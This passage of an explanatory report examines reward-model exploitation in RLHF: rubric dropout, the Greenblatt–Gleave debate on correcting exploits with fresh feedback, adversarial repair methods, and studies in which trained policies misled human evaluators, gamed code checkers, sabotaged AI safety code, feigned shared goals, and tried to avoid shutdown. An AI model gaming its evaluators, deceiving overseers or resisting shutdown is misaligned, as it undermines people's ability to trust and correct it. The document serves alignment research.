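A restrained policy can keep improving without reaching an exploit if the exploit requires answers unlike good ones, but if continued improvement leads to the exploit, restraint mostly delays it. A method that only delays exploitation should reduce the decline in gold score late in training but leave the best gold score about the same.

Rubric dropout mostly fits that description. In medicine, the 8-billion-parameter policy's best score was 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with 50% dropout. In science, its best score was 67.5 without dropout and 69.8 with dropout, and the score then fell by 22 points without dropout and 16 with it. The gap between the runs remained after two full passes through the data, so dropout did more than delay the same collapse by a few steps. But a developer who could have stopped each run at its peak would have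 gained little from dropout.

Many of the faults these policies learned are useful changes taken too far. In the data that Eisenstein and colleagues used, people slightly preferred longer summaries, so some added length would have been an improvement, but the reward models kept rewarding length after it stopped helping. Similarly, covering more of a rubric's criteria improves a thin answer until the answer is full, and after that it adds bloat. No limit on how far a policy can move from its starting model separates the useful part of such a change from the harmful part.

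The brackets and HTML tags in the GSM8K runs are different, because solving arithmetic problems doesn't require them. They resemble the loop trick in Go, which has little to do with playing well. With the same judge, the larger policy ended at 2% accuracy without restraint and 68% with gradient regularization. But the restrained runs were short, and the policy might have learned the exploit in a longer one.

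Reward models probably have errors of both kinds. In summarization, reference resets produced higher gold reward at a similar proxy reward, which suggests that some overoptimization was avoidable, even though policies encounter the length and copying errors as they improve. When an evaluator's errors begin just beyond its good answers, restraining the policy can preserve its gains, but further improvement requires a better evaluator.

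## Can the evaluator be corrected faster than it is exploited?

Developers can improve a reward model during training by retraining it on fresh human comparisons of the policy's latest responses, so that people can mark down any exploit the policy has started to use.

In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt and Adam Gleave debated whether exploitation is a minor problem. Both expected policies to exploit reward models, and both expected fresh feedback to correct many of the exploits. They disagreed about how much feedback that would take and whether the exploits could do harm before they were corrected.

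### Greenblatt: exploits cost extra labels

Greenblatt argues that a reward model only has to rank the responses that the current policy is likely to write, not withstand every possible attack. Each batch of human comparisons makes it accurate for those responses, the policy improves a little, and the next batch covers what the policy writes now. Errors on other responses don't matter until the policy starts writing them, and a KL penalty slows that shift. On this view, a reward model that is easy to exploit needs correcting more often, so robustness is a question of sample efficiency, or how much a system learns from each label.

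Greenblatt also expects the cost to stay manageable, because larger models tend to learn from fewer examples and companies have strong commercial reasons to get more out of each label. A model doesn't need to be very intelligent to exploit a reward model, so the problem should show up early, while developers can still study it safely. If they failed to fix it, the model would be less useful but not dangerous.

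The argument assumes that the policy cannot fool the people who give the feedback. Greenblatt accepts this, but considers fooling people a separate problem that a more robust reward model wouldn't solve.

### Gleave: the cost could be enormous

Gleave agrees with much of this for ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). At worst, the policy would move from one exploit to another and end up useless, but probably not dangerous. However, "lower sample efficiency" could mean needing twice as many labels or a million times as many.

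Suppose exploits are built from 20 surface features, such as a confident opening or an invented citation, each either present or absent in a response. If one correction teaches the reward model to ignore a feature wherever it appears, 20 corrections are enough. If each correction blocks only the exact combination that people saw, there are about a million (2²⁰) combinations to correct. The number of corrections grows linearly with the number of features in the first case and exponentially in the second. Gleave notes that if the second case were typical, developers might as well drop the reward model and have people reward the policy directly.

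Experience with adversarial training makes Gleave pessimistic. KataGo's defenders trained it on known attacks, but slightly different attacks still worked. RLHF produces adversarial examples only as a by-product, so Gleave sees no reason it should do better than training designed to find them.

The need for labels may also grow. Most RLHF so far has brought out abilities that a model already had. Teaching a model to outperform every person at a task could take far more training steps, and people might not be able to supply feedback fast enough. Greenblatt doubts that this much training will be necessary, because predicting the writing of many different people may already require a model to be more capable than any of them. RLHF would then only have to bring that ability out.

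They also discussed DPO, which trains the policy on preferences without a separate reward model. Greenblatt thought this should remove the robustness problem found in ordinary RLHF, while Gleave guessed that it would only make the problem implicit. Rafailov and colleagues later found that the gold reward still rose and then fell under DPO, which supports Gleave's guess.

### What fresh comparisons achieve

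Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated correction directly in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their main reward models had 70 million, and a gold model with 7 billion stood in for people. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions and the gold model compared its answers. The researchers then trained a new reward model, and trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps.

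In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and it fell below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large divergences. Some of this improvement came from more data, because the best version trained each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. But a version that used only the newest 1,000 comparisons also avoided the collapse, so using comparisons from a recent policy helped too.

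The remaining errors also fit Greenblatt's account. In every round, the reward model's scores matched the gold model's most closely when the policy's responses resembled those in the training comparisons, and diverged again as the responses became less similar. Each round of feedback widened the range of responses that the reward model scored accurately.

However, most versions gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained in the fourth. The experiment was too short to tell whether more rounds would have removed it.

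More frequent feedback can also save a lot of labels. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) describes the two extremes. In offline RLHF, every comparison comes from the starting policy. In online RLHF, each new comparison comes from a policy trained on the earlier ones.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared these approaches using a policy with 9 billion parameters. Their best online method updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it did as well as offline RLHF did with 200,000. They project that with a million comparisons it would match offline RLHF with a billion, but that extrapolates well beyond their data.

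Part of the gain came from requesting feedback on more informative pairs of responses. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses, and 100 small networks on top of the reward model predicted which response in each pair people would prefer. The researchers then requested feedback on the pair for which the networks' predictions differed most. This reduces uncertainty efficiently, but it could miss an exploit that all 100 networks wrongly predict people would prefer.

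These results support Greenblatt's expectation that sample efficiency will improve, with two reservations. First, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro provided both the feedback and the final scores, so the experiment could not detect responses that fooled this simulated rater. Second, earlier online training methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to each training signal.

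### Does the √(log M) law support Gleave?

Aouad and colleagues derived a law that seems to describe the exponential growth in required resources that Gleave fears. Under this law, the largest possible gain in gold reward grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A gain of three standard deviations of the gold reward requires the comparisons to cover at least about 90 relevant responses, a gain of four requires about 3,000, and a gain of five requires about 270,000.

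But the proof assumes that developers choose which responses to compare before they know anything about the rewards. Online feedback breaks this assumption, since the policy writes new responses based on what it has learned. Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work.

Choosing comparisons adaptively would not alone beat the limit in their model, which treats each response's reward as independent of all the others. Results for one response therefore give no information about the others and can't guide which untested response to compare next.

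Real responses resemble one another, which could change the result completely. Suppose a policy writes four responses, people pick the best, and training raises the policy's average quality to that level without reducing the variety of its responses. If quality is normally distributed, the best of four is about 1.03 standard deviations above average. Four rounds would raise the average by 4.1 standard deviations using 16 responses. Finding a single response that good from the original policy would take about 30,000 draws.

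This example is very optimistic because it assumes that the policy fully generalizes from each choice, but it shows that the exponential requirement comes from assuming no generalization at all. The law therefore makes Gleave's worry precise but doesn't show that it applies to online feedback. The experiments behind the law don't settle this either, because all their comparisons used responses from one fixed policy. The main disagreement is about how well each correction generalizes, which has to be measured.

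### Attacking the reward model first

Human feedback can correct an exploit only after the policy has started to use it. Developers can also search for exploits and repair the reward model before the policy finds them.

Bukharin and colleagues did this with their attacking policy, which earns reward for responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. They attacked their own small reward models and three leading public ones. The table shows how often the target reward model preferred the attacker's response while a judge preferred the alternative.

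| Reward model attacked | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma, 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The attacking policy, with only 8 billion parameters, found a different weakness in each target. The 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model to text without punctuation. The attacks transferred weakly or not at all between reward models. They may have fooled Llama 405B too, which would explain the low figure of 24%, since people rejected far more of the same kind of response.

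To repair a reward model, researchers paired each successful attack with an ordinary response and labeled the attack as worse. They needed no human labels because extreme disagreement between two reward models was a good sign that an attacker's response was low quality. The correlation between disagreement and gold reward was −0.70 among the attacker's responses but only −0.05 among ordinary ones, so disagreement would not replace human labels for grading ordinary responses.

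Two rounds of retraining on these pairs stopped the attack. Policies trained against the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before, though their highest gold reward was only slightly better. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

Exploitation here tripled the resources needed for training, which is much closer to Greenblatt's picture than to an exponential increase. But the repaired models were tested only against the attack method used to train them. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks also made the final policy worse, probably because the attacks were too similar to one another. This suggests the method explored only part of the exploit region. It would also miss any response that both reward models overrate.

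*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) repairs the reward model and the policy together. A separate language model writes harmful requests by combining a topic, a persona, a goal and a persuasive tactic. For example, it might write as a forensics expert who needs a realistic deepfake for a courtroom demonstration. It also writes a harmful and a safe answer to each request, to test whether the reward model can tell them apart.

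The most serious failures occur when the policy gives a harmful answer and the reward model scores it highly, because ordinary training would then encourage such answers. The researchers therefore retrain the reward model first and then use it to train the policy, which would otherwise learn from the same faulty scores again.

In this case, corrections generalized well. The share of attacks that exposed a weakness in the system fell from 63.5% in the first round to 4.3% after the repair. After training on 2,000 targeted examples, the policy responded safely to 91% of requests in HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, compared with 88% after training on 10,800 general safety comparisons.

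However, the second round used the same kinds of attack as the first, and the method doesn't cover others, such as strings of optimized characters. The repairs also made the policy refuse 10% of harmless requests, up from 7%. Many of the remaining failures involved ambiguous requests on which people might disagree, and the researchers expect that eliminating these failures would lead to many more refusals.

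### Repairing a rubric before training

A rubric can have gaps even if the judge applies it perfectly. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding and closing them. One language model tries to write a response that satisfies every criterion despite a serious fault. If the grader gives it full marks and another model confirms the fault, a third model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The cycle runs up to seven times for each question.

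In one example, a rubric checks only whether a response names the capital of France, so a response that names Paris but places it in Asia can earn full marks. The revised rubric also checks the location.

Given pairs of responses in which one was known to be better, RubricArmor's rubrics picked the better response 77% of the time, compared with 74% for the best competing method and 70% for rubrics written in a single step. Accuracy was only 72% when a model described possible faults instead of writing out bad responses, perhaps because some of these hypothetical faults led to criteria that penalized good answers.

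Accuracy rose quickly in the first few cycles and then leveled off, while the average number of criteria hardly changed. The rubrics improved mainly because their criteria became more precise.

Policies trained with the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, usually by small margins. For one policy with 3 billion parameters, training with these rubrics raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 15.6% to 24.3%, while the best competing rubrics raised it to 22.8%.

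This is only indirect evidence that the repairs reduced exploitation. The gains remained after correcting for length and style, which policies often exploit, but the researchers did not track whether policies found new gaps during training. The method also relies on language models to recognize faults, so any fault they miss will remain in the rubric.

### When people can't judge the answer

All these methods need someone or something to recognize a bad response. Greenblatt's argument is weakest where people can't recognize one, because more feedback would then strengthen the exploit.

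Wen and colleagues showed that RLHF can teach language models to mislead human evaluators. The evaluators had between 3 and 10 minutes to judge either an answer to a reading question or a computer program. After RLHF, the policies were more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. Some policies learned to support wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. Others learned to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests and were harder to read.

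The evaluators worked under time pressure, and people with more time or better tools might have caught more errors. But a company that needs many thousands of comparisons also has limited time. The GPT-4o update had a related problem, since users' ratings probably encouraged the flattery that OpenAI later tried to remove. Training a reward model to predict the same people's ratings more accurately would not have helped in either case.

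Asghari and colleagues had success with online feedback, but they expect comparing responses to become too difficult for people as AI improves. They suggest that AI systems could help, for example by explaining why one response is better so that a person can check the explanation. These systems could also have exploitable errors.

Gleave has suggested that Greenblatt's argument might extend to this situation if the evaluator copied people's judgments wherever those are reliable and answered "I don't know" everywhere else, including on suspicious inputs. Other methods, such as breaking a question into parts that people can check, would then handle the uncertain cases. This may be easier than building an evaluator that is never wrong, but the evaluator would have to recognize inputs designed to fool it, and researchers have not yet built one that does so reliably.

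### Does exploitation have lasting effects?

Correcting the evaluator removes the reward for an exploit, but the policy may already have learned from it. Gleave worries that rewarding bad behavior, even briefly, could build up a part of the policy that works against its developers. Later training might remove that part or teach it to avoid detection. Greenblatt sees no strong reason to expect this from a policy that occasionally learns a new way to fool a reward model. Gleave would worry about exploitable evaluators even without this risk.

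Wolf and colleagues found one simple, lasting effect of overoptimization. When they continued training an overoptimized policy, better reward models often could not restore its performance. Its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses, which leaves reinforcement learning with few different responses to reward. Starting each round from a policy partway between the old one and the one it had been trained from worked better on average, but did not restore performance in the worst cases.

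A November 2025 Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found much more worrying effects. The researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real coding environments where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to behave badly in ways the training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' goals. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

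Ordinary safety training only partly fixed this. The model behaved well in conversations like those used in the training, but it continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent. This resembles one of the outcomes Gleave feared, although the model may not have been hiding anything, and the correction may just have failed to generalize.

The study is evidence against the general claim that exploiting a reward is harmless, but it does not show that exploiting a reward model or a judge has the same effect. The exploits targeted programs that checked code, for instance by making the program exit early and report success. The model also had reason to see these tricks as cheating, which seems to have mattered. When the researchers told it during training that such tricks were acceptable, it still learned them, but most of the wider misbehavior disappeared.

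*School of Reward Hacks*, another 2025 study, used a broader range of exploits, including ways to satisfy a grader of written work without writing well. It fine-tuned models on more than 1,000 examples of cheating at harmless tasks, such as writing poems. One of the models, GPT-4.1, later gave harmful advice and tried to avoid being shut down. But these models learned by imitating obvious cheating, not by discovering an evaluator's errors through reinforcement learning.

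How a policy exploits its evaluator may therefore matter more than whether it does. Wang's policies made ordinary arithmetic mistakes that their judges missed, and those mistakes would have given a policy no indication that it was cheating. Kenton and colleagues' policy inserted comments written as if by its judge, and that behavior is much closer to what Anthropic's study found.

Gleave proposed a way to avoid the risk altogether. Developers would train a policy against the current reward model, collect human feedback on its responses, then discard the policy and return to the previous checkpoint. They would train again with the corrected reward model and repeat until people approved of the result. The policy they kept would never have earned reward for an exploit that people caught.

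The most robust version of Wolf and colleagues' experiment worked in much the same way, but restarted policy training from the original model each time. This avoided the problems of continuing from an overoptimized policy, but the experiment kept only the last of four policies, so three-quarters of the policy training served only to find errors in the reward model. Gleave suggested using this kind of slowdown to measure how much an evaluator's weaknesses matter in practice.
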